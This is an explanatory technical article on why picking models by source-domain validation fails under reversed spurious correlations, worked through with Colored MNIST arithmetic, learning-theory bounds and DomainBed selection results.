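# Why choosing models by source-domain validation fails when a spurious correlation reverses

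## Domains, spurious features and validation accuracy

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several places and then using it in a place that supplied no data. A company might train a diagnostic classifier on scans from four hospitals and install it in a fifth. Its engineers train many versions and usually pick the one with the highest accuracy on scans from the four hospitals that they held back from training. This can go badly wrong when some feature of the scans is correlated with disease in the four hospitals but with health in the fifth. The versions that rely most on that feature then score best in the four hospitals and worst in the fifth.

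The background in photographs of cows is a simple example of a misleading feature. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a few such photographs through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. When the cow was on a beach, the top five labels were for the water and the shore, and none was for an animal. For another seaside picture, the service returned "mammal" but not "cow".

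Because a few pictures are only anecdotal evidence, Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take a photo when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% of images from nine new locations. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Background clutter is therefore probably part of the problem, but lighting and camera angle also change with location. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the general point that a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a model relies on the background.

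A cleaner test keeps the animal the same and changes the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tests CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, on a dataset that shows the same birds against water and against land. CLIP classified waterbirds correctly 88.3% of the time over water and 70.1% over land, and landbirds 99.1% of the time over land and 90.5% over water. Since the birds are the same, the background must account for the difference. Newer and larger models may still have this weakness, as *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats background shortcuts as a current problem.

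### Domains, features and candidates

A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital or one camera location, with its own joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Many papers call it an environment. The source domains provide the labelled data for training and validation, and the target domain is the unseen one where people will use the model. Training a model to do well on the target domain without any data from it requires assuming that something about the data stays the same across domains.

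An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in all the domains under consideration, while a spurious feature has a relation that changes between them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. Green is correlated with cows in both countries, but the strength of the correlation differs, which suggests that it could change further. The shape of a cow is the same in both. Invariance alone does not make a rule useful, because a rule that gives the same answer for every picture uses no spurious features but predicts poorly.

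The harm a spurious feature does depends on how its relation to the label changes. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. In a clinic where nobody photographs rulers, that cue is useless. A correlation reversal, in which the feature is positively associated with the label in the sources and negatively in the target, is worse. With two equally common classes, a classifier that follows a useless cue has 50% accuracy, and following a reversed cue lowers accuracy below that.

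Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the source data and looks for the model with the lowest average error, whichever features achieve it. Pooling also discards the evidence that green went with cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other.

A training project produces many candidate models. Engineers try different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the size of each learning step. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, and may also compare architectures or training algorithms. Source validation means choosing the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source domains.

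### Why held-out accuracy normally works

Choosing a model by validation accuracy comes with a guarantee when the model will be used on data from the same distribution as the validation data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, argues for this by treating validation as selection from a finite list.

Take one candidate and n labelled examples that played no part in its training. The candidate gets each example right or wrong, so its validation accuracy is an average of n independent coin flips, and the bias of the coin is the candidate's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays far from the truth:

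P( |validation accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Now take K candidates. The chance that at least one of their scores is off by ε or more cannot exceed the sum of the K separate chances, which is 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting that sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the margin within which all K scores are accurate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

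With 20 candidates, 10,000 validation examples and a 5% tolerance for failure, ε is about 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 candidates it rises only to 2.3 points, because ε depends on K through a logarithm. The number of examples matters more. With 20 candidates and 1,000 examples, ε is 5.8 points.

The top scorer, A, is at most 2ε less accurate than the truly best candidate, B. This is because B's score is at most ε below its true accuracy, A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true accuracy is at most ε below its own score. In the example with 20 candidates and 10,000 examples, 2ε is about 3.7 points, though typical losses are smaller.

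The simple calculation applies only if the candidates do not depend on the validation data, so it no longer applies if an engineer looks at the scores and then designs new candidates to beat them. A's validation score is also likely to overstate its accuracy, because luck helps determine which candidate scores highest, so an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

The condition that matters most here is Seldin's assumption that the examples are independent draws and that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Seldin warns that the results are not valid otherwise, and gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

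Domain generalisation gives up the same-distribution assumption from the start. Held-out source data still measure source accuracy perfectly well, but the engineers want to know about target accuracy, and the error in using one for the other has two parts:

target accuracy − validation accuracy = (target accuracy − source accuracy) + (source accuracy − validation accuracy)

More validation data shrinks the second bracketed term but not the first. If every candidate loses ten points of accuracy between source and target, their ranking doesn't change and the top scorer is still the best choice. Selection can fail when some candidates lose much more than others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, conclude that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumptions about how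 the target relates to the sources.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. The fifth hospital may have older patients, but a given scan has the same label probabilities there as elsewhere. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input can call for a different prediction. Much of the research on distribution shift has dealt with covariate shift, according to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025).

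Covariate shift is a milder problem for model selection than concept shift. Under covariate shift, one ideal classifier serves both domains, at least for the kinds of input that the sources contain. But real candidates fall short of the ideal in different ways, so a model that does well on young patients and poorly on old ones can be more accurate than its rivals in the sources and less accurate in the fifth hospital. If a concept shift is strong enough to change which label is more probable for some inputs, even the ideal classifier differs between domains, and no single model can be best in both.

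Whether a cow on a beach is an example of covariate shift or concept shift depends on what one counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the cow is still labelled "cow", and P(Y | X) has not changed. If the input is only the background, the probability of "cow" given sand has changed a great deal. Zhang and colleagues use this relation between the label and the spurious part of the input to define a spurious correlation. If no source photograph shows a cow on sand, the sources also contain nothing to compare the new photographs with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the source and target inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement.

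Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits, avoids this ambiguity. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz identify it as the only one of the seven datasets in their DomainBed test suite where the domain changes the mapping from image to label.

### Tied candidates and wrongly ranked candidates

Source validation can fail to find a good target model because the candidates have similar accuracy on source data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that have about the same held-out accuracy but behave differently in other domains. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard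 deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted images, and the confidence intervals included zero, so choosing the copy with the highest ordinary accuracy is close to choosing at random for performance on corrupted images.

Correlation reversal causes a different failure, in which source validation separates the candidates clearly and puts them in the wrong order. A small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and the data arise as follows:

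- X₁ is random noise with variance 10.
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise with variance 10.
- X₂ is Y plus independent noise with variance 1.

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. A model that uses only X₁ has an average squared error of 10. The best linear model that uses both variables has weights of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂, and an error of about 0.9. The second model will therefore have the lower error on any reasonable validation set drawn from this domain.

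In the target domain, the only change is that X₂ equals minus Y plus noise. The candidate that uses only X₁ still has an error of 10, while the other's error rises to about 70. Always guessing zero would give an error of 20, so the candidate that did best on source data does far worse than a rule that ignores the inputs.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, call this second failure misspecification. They distinguish it from underspecification by plotting each candidate as a dot, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis. Underspecified candidates typically form a vertical line, and wrongly ranked ones form a line that slopes down. D'Amour and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and call a failure structural when the best possible source model has to use the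 spurious feature. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower on the source data.

The two failures call for different remedies. If the candidates are tied on source validation accuracy, an additional test can pick out a good one without lowering source accuracy. If they are wrongly ranked, the candidate that does best in the target has a lower source score than its rivals, so a tie-breaker among the top scorers will never select it. Choosing that candidate means giving up some source accuracy, which requires a reason to believe that doing so will improve accuracy in the target.

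The size of the validation set affects how model selection fails. Suppose two candidates differ by one point in true source accuracy, and the more accurate one leads because it relies on a feature whose correlation with the label reverses in the target. With 1,000 validation examples, sampling noise can easily hide the difference, and the engineer will sometimes pick the better model for the target by luck. With 100,000 examples, the bound for two candidates puts 2ε just under one point, so the engineer will pick the wrong model at least 95% of the time.

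## Working out which rule validation will choose on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that a model can predict the label from either the shape of a handwritten digit or its colour. Because they set every probability in the dataset, we can calculate without training a model how accurate a rule based on shape or colour will be in each domain, and which rule source-domain validation will choose.

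### Building the dataset

The raw material is MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image goes through four steps:

1. The image gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. The preliminary label flips with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, which models have to predict.
3. A colour code copies the final label and then flips with probability p.
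4. The digit turns red if the colour code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only p differs between domains. It is 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the target. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), which uses the same design, has 25,000 images in each source domain and 10,000 in the target.

An image of a 7 has a preliminary label of 1, and its final label is 1 with probability 0.75. If the final label is 1, the digit is red 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the source domain, but 10% of the time in the target domain.

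The random flips in step 2 are called label noise. The drawing doesn't show which labels were flipped, so a model that reads every digit perfectly still gets 25% of the labels wrong. Colour is based on the label after these flips, so it contains information about them that shape lacks. A prediction from shape is wrong when step 2 flips the label, and one from colour is wrong when step 3 flips the code. The two flips are independent.

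The accuracy of each simple rule follows directly from these probabilities:

| Rule | Source with p = 0.2 | Source with p = 0.1 | Pooled sources | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour rule | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Same answer every time | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Opposite of the colour rule | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |

Source validation will choose the colour rule, which is ten points more accurate than the shape rule on the pooled sources. In the target, the colour rule is 65 points less accurate than the shape rule and 40 points less accurate than a model that ignores its input.

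The best rule for the target is the opposite of the colour rule, but nothing in the source data supports choosing it. The shape rule is the best one an engineer could defend without seeing the target, because its accuracy is the same in both source domains. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore list 75% accuracy as the optimum for an invariant model.

### Why nothing beats the colour rule on the source data

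A classifier that combines shape and colour might seem likely to beat either alone. To see whether it can, convert each cue's accuracy into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When two cues err independently and the labels are equally common, their log-odds simply add up. On the pooled sources they are:

shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

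colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

If both cues point to the same label, their log-odds add up to 2.83, so that label is correct with probability 94.4%. If they conflict, the log-odds for colour are larger by 0.64, so the label colour points to is correct with probability 65.4%. Shape never outweighs colour, so the most accurate classifier possible predicts the same label as the colour rule on every image.

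The same holds within each source domain, where the log-odds for colour are 1.39 and 2.20, so giving one domain more weight than the other doesn't change which rule is chosen. Choosing the candidate with the highest accuracy in its worst source domain would also select the colour rule, which scores 80% there, while the shape rule scores 75%.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reached the same result by a different method. They replaced each image with two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each either +1 or −1, and worked out which predictor minimises squared error on the two sources. That predictor outputs 0.89 when both cues are +1, and 0.31 when colour is +1 and shape is −1. These are the 94.4% and 65.4% probabilities from the log-odds, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The ERM predictor uses shape only to adjust its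 confidence.

After the reversal, this predictor gives the wrong label 90% of the time. Its squared loss (half the average squared error) is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor based on shape alone and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

### What a point of source accuracy costs in the target

Trained networks usually fall somewhere between the shape rule and the colour rule. What separates them is how they handle images on which the two cues conflict. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of images of each kind:

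| Which cues point to the correct label | Pooled sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The middle two rows are the conflicts, which make up 32.5% of the source images and 70% of the target images. Suppose a candidate gives the shared answer when the cues agree, follows colour on a random fraction t of the conflicts, and follows shape on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

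source accuracy = 0.6375 + 0.2125t + 0.1125(1 − t) = 0.75 + 0.10t

target accuracy = 0.075 + 0.025t + 0.675(1 − t) = 0.75 − 0.65t

Relying more on colour lowers target accuracy by 6.5 points for each point of source accuracy it adds. A candidate that follows colour on half of the conflicts has a source accuracy of 80% and a target accuracy of 42.5%. Any candidate on this line with a source accuracy above about 78.8% has a target accuracy below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

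Following colour loses so much accuracy in the target partly because colour and shape conflict more than twice as often there as in the source. The conflicts are also more one-sided in the target, where shape is right in 96% of them. In the source, colour is right in 65% of conflicts, so following it brings only a modest gain.

### When the ranking inverts

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let a be the accuracy of the shape rule in every domain, q the accuracy of the colour rule in the pooled sources and r its accuracy in the target. Switching from shape to colour on all source conflicts gains the images where only colour is right, a share of (1 − a)q, and loses those where only shape is right, a share of a(1 − q). The difference is q − a. Doing the same for the target gives:

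source accuracy = a + (q − a)t

target accuracy = a − (a − r)t

The ranking inverts when q > a > r, meaning that colour is more accurate than shape in the sources and less accurate in the target. This can happen even if the correlation doesn't reverse. If the colour rule were 60% accurate in the target, colour would still be positively associated with the label. Source validation would again choose the wrong rule, because colour is 85% accurate in the sources and shape is 75% accurate in both the sources and the target.

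*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with the usual two source domains and 20% label noise, which made the shape rule 80% accurate. ERM's accuracy was 88.4% on test images where colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time, 55.0% where it disagreed half the time and 21.7% where it disagreed 90% of the time. In the middle case, colour was unrelated to the label, but relying on it still left ERM 25 points below the shape rule. The formula reproduces all three figures to within 0.1 points if the model followed colour on about 83% of the images where colour and shape conflicted.

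Label noise matters because it lowers a. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) assumes that invariant features would separate the classes perfectly without label noise, which makes them at least as accurate as the spurious ones in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule would overtake the colour rule on the pooled sources if the noise fell below 15%. Source validation would then choose the shape rule, provided a candidate had learned it.

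Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, varied the label noise in a similar dataset. They trained networks to fit every training label, then tested them on images without label noise and with a weaker correlation between colour and label. With little noise in the training data, networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy. With more noise, the relationship became negative, even though the colour correlation had only weakened, not reversed. The inequality would predict this change, but it's probably not the whole explanation. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the change largely to networks memorising wrong labels with the help of irrelevant features, which the two-rule calculation leaves out.

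A reversal alone also doesn't guarantee the failure. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one source and 25% in the other. ERM then predicts from shape whenever the two conflict. When colour's correlation with the label reverses in the target, so that they disagree 90% of the time, the model's accuracy stays at 90%.

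However, choosing by squared loss instead of accuracy would still be a mistake in this example. The ERM predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.16 in the two sources, and the shape-only predictor has 0.18 in both, so validation would choose ERM. In the target, ERM's loss rises to 0.28 while the shape-only predictor's stays at 0.18. Colour doesn't change the predicted labels here, but it makes the model confident about the wrong images. Teney and colleagues prove that the same trade-off between source and target loss can occur in a simple linear model. Selection by loss can therefore fail where selection by accuracy does not.

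### Why more validation data does not help

Suppose an engineer scores the shape rule and the colour rule on the same n held-out source images. On each image, the colour rule gains a point on the shape rule with probability 0.2125, loses one with probability 0.1125, and otherwise ties. The average gain is 0.10, and the variance is 0.325 − 0.10² = 0.315, so the standard error of the measured gap is:

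√0.315 / √n ≈ 0.56 / √n

With 100 validation images, the standard error of the ten-point accuracy gap is 5.6 points, and the shape rule scores higher roughly 4% of the time. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the chance that the shape rule scores higher is about one in 100 million. Holding out a fifth of the 50,000 source images gives 10,000, which makes the gap about 18 standard errors.

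Having more candidates doesn't make a lucky choice much more likely. To reach even 60% target accuracy, a candidate on the line can follow colour on at most 23% of the conflicts. Its source accuracy is then at most 77.3%, at least 7.7 points below the colour rule's. With 10,000 validation images, that gap is more than 15 standard errors.

More training data may not help either. In a simulation with linear models, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy when the labels were noisy.

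### What a general bound on target error says here

Learning theory does offer guarantees that connect source error to target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one that covers every classifier h in a class H. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Here d is the HΔH-divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in H. The other quantity, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

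The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this lowest sum. If h is wrong on a target image, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source, which cannot exceed the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

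Let H contain just the shape rule and the colour rule. They disagree on 32.5% of source images and 70% of target images, so ½d is 0.375. The two errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for the shape rule and 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.05 for the colour rule, so λ is 0.50. For the colour rule, the bound becomes:

target error ≤ 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.50 = 1.025

The bound is true but uninformative because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. For the shape rule it is 1.125, although the actual target error is 0.25. The bound also ranks the two rules in the wrong order. Source error is the only term that differs between candidates, so choosing a model by the bound would give the same result as source validation. Adding more classifiers to H wouldn't help, since that can't reduce d, and no classifier based on shape and colour has a lower combined error than the shape rule.

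Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and we cannot expect training on the source alone to produce a good target classifier. In Colored MNIST, λ is large only because of the label noise. Without the noise, λ would be zero, the two rules would disagree on 15% of source images and 90% of target images, and the bound for the colour rule would be 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90, which equals its target error. But the shape rule would then make no errors on the source data, so source validation would choose it anyway.

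### How trained networks compare with the calculation

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two source domains in three ways. One was ERM. Another was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty meant to discourage reliance on features like colour. The third was ERM on grayscale images, which makes colour unavailable. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy over ten runs:

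| Training method | Source training images | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

An engineer who selected models by source accuracy would choose ERM over the grayscale model, gaining 13.9 points in the source domains but losing 55.9 in the target. Choosing ERM over IRM would gain 16.6 points in the source domains and lose 49.8 in the target.

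These ratios are smaller than 6.5 to 1, for reasons that have little to do with colour. The source accuracies were measured on training images, so they are not validation scores. No classifier can be expected to exceed 85% on fresh source images, so ERM must have memorised some labels to reach 87.4%. Its target accuracy of 17.1% fits a model that follows colour on 89% of the conflicts, which would score about 84% on fresh source images. The grayscale model falls about two points short of 75%, probably because it misreads some digits. IRM is also below the line, which gives a source accuracy of about 76% at IRM's target accuracy.

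*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) tests the colour rule directly, using a classifier programmed to use only colour. The classifier's accuracy was 85.0% in the sources and 10.1% in the target, almost exactly as calculated. ERM had 86.3% and 13.8% in the same experiments, so the trained network behaved much like the programmed rule. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ERM by source validation, its target accuracy was 10.0%, an even closer match.

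Some training methods produce models that use colour in reverse. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that the method LFF learned an "anti-color" classifier whose accuracy on the training data was below chance. A milder version may appear in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026), which compares source and target risk for checkpoints from its own training method. In the reversed domain, many checkpoints had a source risk of about 0.35 to 0.42 and a target risk of about 0.22 to 0.30. If these are error rates, the best checkpoints beat the shape rule's 25% target error, which only a model that sometimes uses colour in reverse can do. Their source accuracy was at least ten points below the shape rule's, so source validation would have ranked them below it.

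*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports how the selection problem arose in an independent attempt to reproduce the 2019 results. When the penalty was too weak, the network behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the target. After trying many settings, the programmer got above 70% in training and 60% in the target by stopping training when accuracy was acceptable in every domain, including the target. The programmer admitted this was bad practice, but had found no principled way to decide when to stop from the source domains alone.

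## What the three standard selection procedures choose

The programmer who decided when to stop training by watching target accuracy was using one of three common selection procedures. Researchers often used one without saying which, or didn't report how they chose their hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (ICLR 2021) defined all three and compared them in DomainBed. The models are old, but the experiment is still useful because each procedure chose from the same random searches, and one of the targets was the reversed domain of Colored MNIST.

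### How each procedure works

The company described at the beginning has scans from four hospitals and wants to install its classifier in a fifth. Suppose its engineers are comparing 20 hyperparameter settings.

Source validation means training one model per setting on data from all four hospitals and keeping the one that does best on the held-out scans. This assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions.

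With leave-one-domain-out validation, the engineers train four models per setting, each on three of the four source hospitals, and test each model on the hospital left out. A setting's score is the average of its four accuracies. They then train a final model with the best setting on all four hospitals, for a total of 81 models, compared with 20 for source validation. This method assumes that all five hospitals are draws from one distribution over hospitals, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a meta-distribution, and that the goal is to do well on average over it. A hospital left out of training can then stand in for the fifth. But four hospitals are a very small sample, which may not include an unusual kind of hospital.

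With oracle selection, the engineers choose the model that is most accurate on labelled scans from the fifth hospital. This needs no assumption about how the hospitals are related, but it does need target labels, and an engineer with enough of them could train on them instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reject it as a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but use it to find out how good the available candidates were.

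*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* recommends that anyone who proposes a domain generalisation algorithm also specify how to choose its hyperparameters, because the algorithm is incomplete without that. It also recommends that researchers who report oracle results label them as such and limit the selection procedure's access to the target domain.

A procedure can be fair for comparing algorithms without being a good way to choose a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses source validation because it leaks no information about the test domain, but acknowledges that it may not be the best way to select a model.

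### The DomainBed experiment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models in total to test 14 training algorithms on seven image datasets, making each domain the target in turn. For each algorithm and target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and each selection procedure chose among the resulting models. They split every domain 80/20 and used the larger part for training and final evaluation and the smaller part for selection. They repeated the study twice with new settings, initial weights and splits, so the standard errors also include the variation from these random choices.

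The oracle used each setting's target accuracy only at the last checkpoint, so it could not choose when to stop training. Source validation and leave-one-domain-out validation choose the training step as well as the setting in *model_selection.py*, the file in Facebook's DomainBed code that implements all three procedures. Source validation could therefore have picked any model that the oracle picked.

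The results tables label the two usual source domains of Colored MNIST +90% and +80%, and the reversed domain −90%. The table below gives target accuracy for ERM, for IRM and for VREx, a method that penalises differences in error between source domains:

| Selection procedure | Algorithm | Target +90% | Target +80% | Target −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
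| Source validation | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Source validation | VREx | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | VREx | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Oracle | VREx | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

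The paper's appendix lists the domains as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, but these domain labels imply that colour disagrees with the class label at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The appendix is probably wrong. Continuum's *DomainBed*, a documentation page for a software library that rebuilds the dataset, uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The results also suggest that 0.3 is an error. At that rate, colour would be right 70% of the time, less often than shape, and no classifier could be expected to exceed 75% in that domain. But one of the 14 algorithms, ARM, scored 76.5% there with a standard error of 0.3.

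### Good candidates that source validation rejected

When the −90% domain is the target, the two sources are the ones in the earlier calculation, and the results of source validation match its prediction. All 14 algorithms score between 9.8% and 10.5%, close to the colour rule's 10%.

Algorithms with such different designs can score almost the same because most of them behave like ERM under some settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, for instance when the weight on a penalty is close to zero. On Colored MNIST, those settings should also have the highest source accuracy, because nothing in them discourages the use of colour. An engineer who uses source validation to tune a method designed to avoid spurious features can therefore end up with something like ERM.

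The oracle results show that the searches had produced better models than the ones source validation chose. For IRM, source validation chose models with 10.2% target accuracy when models with 58.5% were available. For VREx, the figures were 10.2% and 55.2%. The standard errors of the oracle figures are 3.3 and 4.0 points, far too small to explain the gaps.

Comparing these numbers with the shape rule's 75% gives a rough idea of how much of the failure is due to selection and how much to training:

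| Algorithm | Shortfall from 75% under source validation | Part the oracle recovers | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.0 | 18.7 | 46.3 |
| IRM | 64.8 | 48.3 | 16.5 |
| VREx | 64.8 | 45.0 | 19.8 |

Selection accounts for most of the shortfall for IRM and VREx, but less than a third of it for ERM, because no final checkpoint in ERM's searches was very accurate in the target domain. A better selection procedure can't help much when all the candidates rely on colour. Most of the other algorithms had the same problem as ERM, with oracle accuracies between 24.9% and 36.8%. The exception was MMD, which tries to make the distribution of learned features the same in every domain and reached 50.6%, about what a network would score by guessing.

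The oracle figures could be too low because only final checkpoints were considered. An ERM network that has barely started training is still guessing, and would score about 50% in the reversed domain, well above the oracle result of 28.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their oracle results can be pessimistic for this reason, and also optimistic because the selection uses target data.

Comparisons between algorithms under the oracle also need care, because an algorithm with more hyperparameters has more freedom to fit the target, according to *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023). On Colored MNIST, the search for ERM varied only the learning rate and batch size, while the searches for IRM and VREx also varied the penalty weight, from 0.1 to 100,000, and the length of a warm-up period. Some of the 30-point lead that IRM and VREx have over ERM may come from this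 wider search. The comparison between 10.2% and 58.5% isn't affected, since both figures are for IRM and come from the same searches.

### Why the other two targets are easy

ERM reaches about 72% when either of the other domains is the target, because colour predicts the label poorly in the pooled sources. If the target is the +80% domain, the sources are the +90% and −90% domains. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, so if the sources are equal in size, it agrees 50% of the time overall and doesn't help predict the label. Shape is still right 75% of the time. If the target is the +90% domain, colour agrees with the label in 45% of the pooled source images. The best rule using colour alone is then to predict the opposite label, which is right 55% of the time, still far below the 75% for shape.

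In both cases the model with the best source accuracy classifies by shape, so source validation picks a good model for the target. ERM scores 72.9% on the +80% target, almost the same as the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues measured for a network given no colour information. It scores slightly lower on the +90% target, at 71.7%, perhaps because the network learns from the sources to predict the opposite of what colour suggests when a digit is hard to read. That helps a little in the sources but is wrong 90% of the time in this target.

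Among the checkpoints that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared, source risk was close to target risk for the +90% and +80% targets, but not for the reversed one. So having a reversed domain in the dataset is not enough to make source validation fail. If the reversed domain is one of the sources, colour becomes less useful for predicting the label during training, and ordinary training works.

ARM scored 82.0% and 76.5% on these two targets, more than shape alone allows. It gives the classifier a learned summary of the domain along with each image. Colour is useless in the pooled sources but very useful once the kind of domain is identified, so ARM probably learned to detect when colour agrees with the label. For the reversed target, colour agrees with the label in both sources, so training included no domain with the opposite relationship, and ARM scored 10.2%.

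### What leave-one-domain-out validation rewards

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests each setting on a domain that the model has not seen. In DomainBed, it still did no better than source validation for ERM on the reversed target, and it did much worse on the other two targets.

With two source domains, the procedure trains one model on each and tests it on the other. Ordinary training on a single domain leads to whichever use of colour works there, because colour beats shape in all three domains if the model may use it in either direction. The following scores are arithmetic from the design. They assume that an ERM model follows the best colour-based rule for its one training domain:

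| Target | Source domains | ERM's average score on the domain left out | Shape rule | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90% | +90% and +80% | (80 + 90) / 2 = 85% | 75% | 50% |
| +90% | +80% and −90% | (10 + 20) / 2 = 15% | 75% | 50% |
| +80% | +90% and −90% | (10 + 10) / 2 = 10% | 75% | 50% |

In the first row, each model is trained on one source domain and validated on the other, where colour still predicts the label. The colour rule therefore beats the shape rule by ten points, the same margin as under source validation. Retraining on both source domains with the selected setting produces a model that relies on colour and gets 10% accuracy in the target domain.

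In the other two rows, the domain left out has the opposite correlation, so whatever a model has learned about colour lowers its score there. The shape rule would score highest by a wide margin, but ordinary training on one domain doesn't produce it. Of the models that training does produce, the one that scores best has learned nothing and guesses. The procedure can select such a model because it also chooses the training step, and a network has learned very little at an early step. This is probably why ERM scores 50.0% and 50.1% on these targets.

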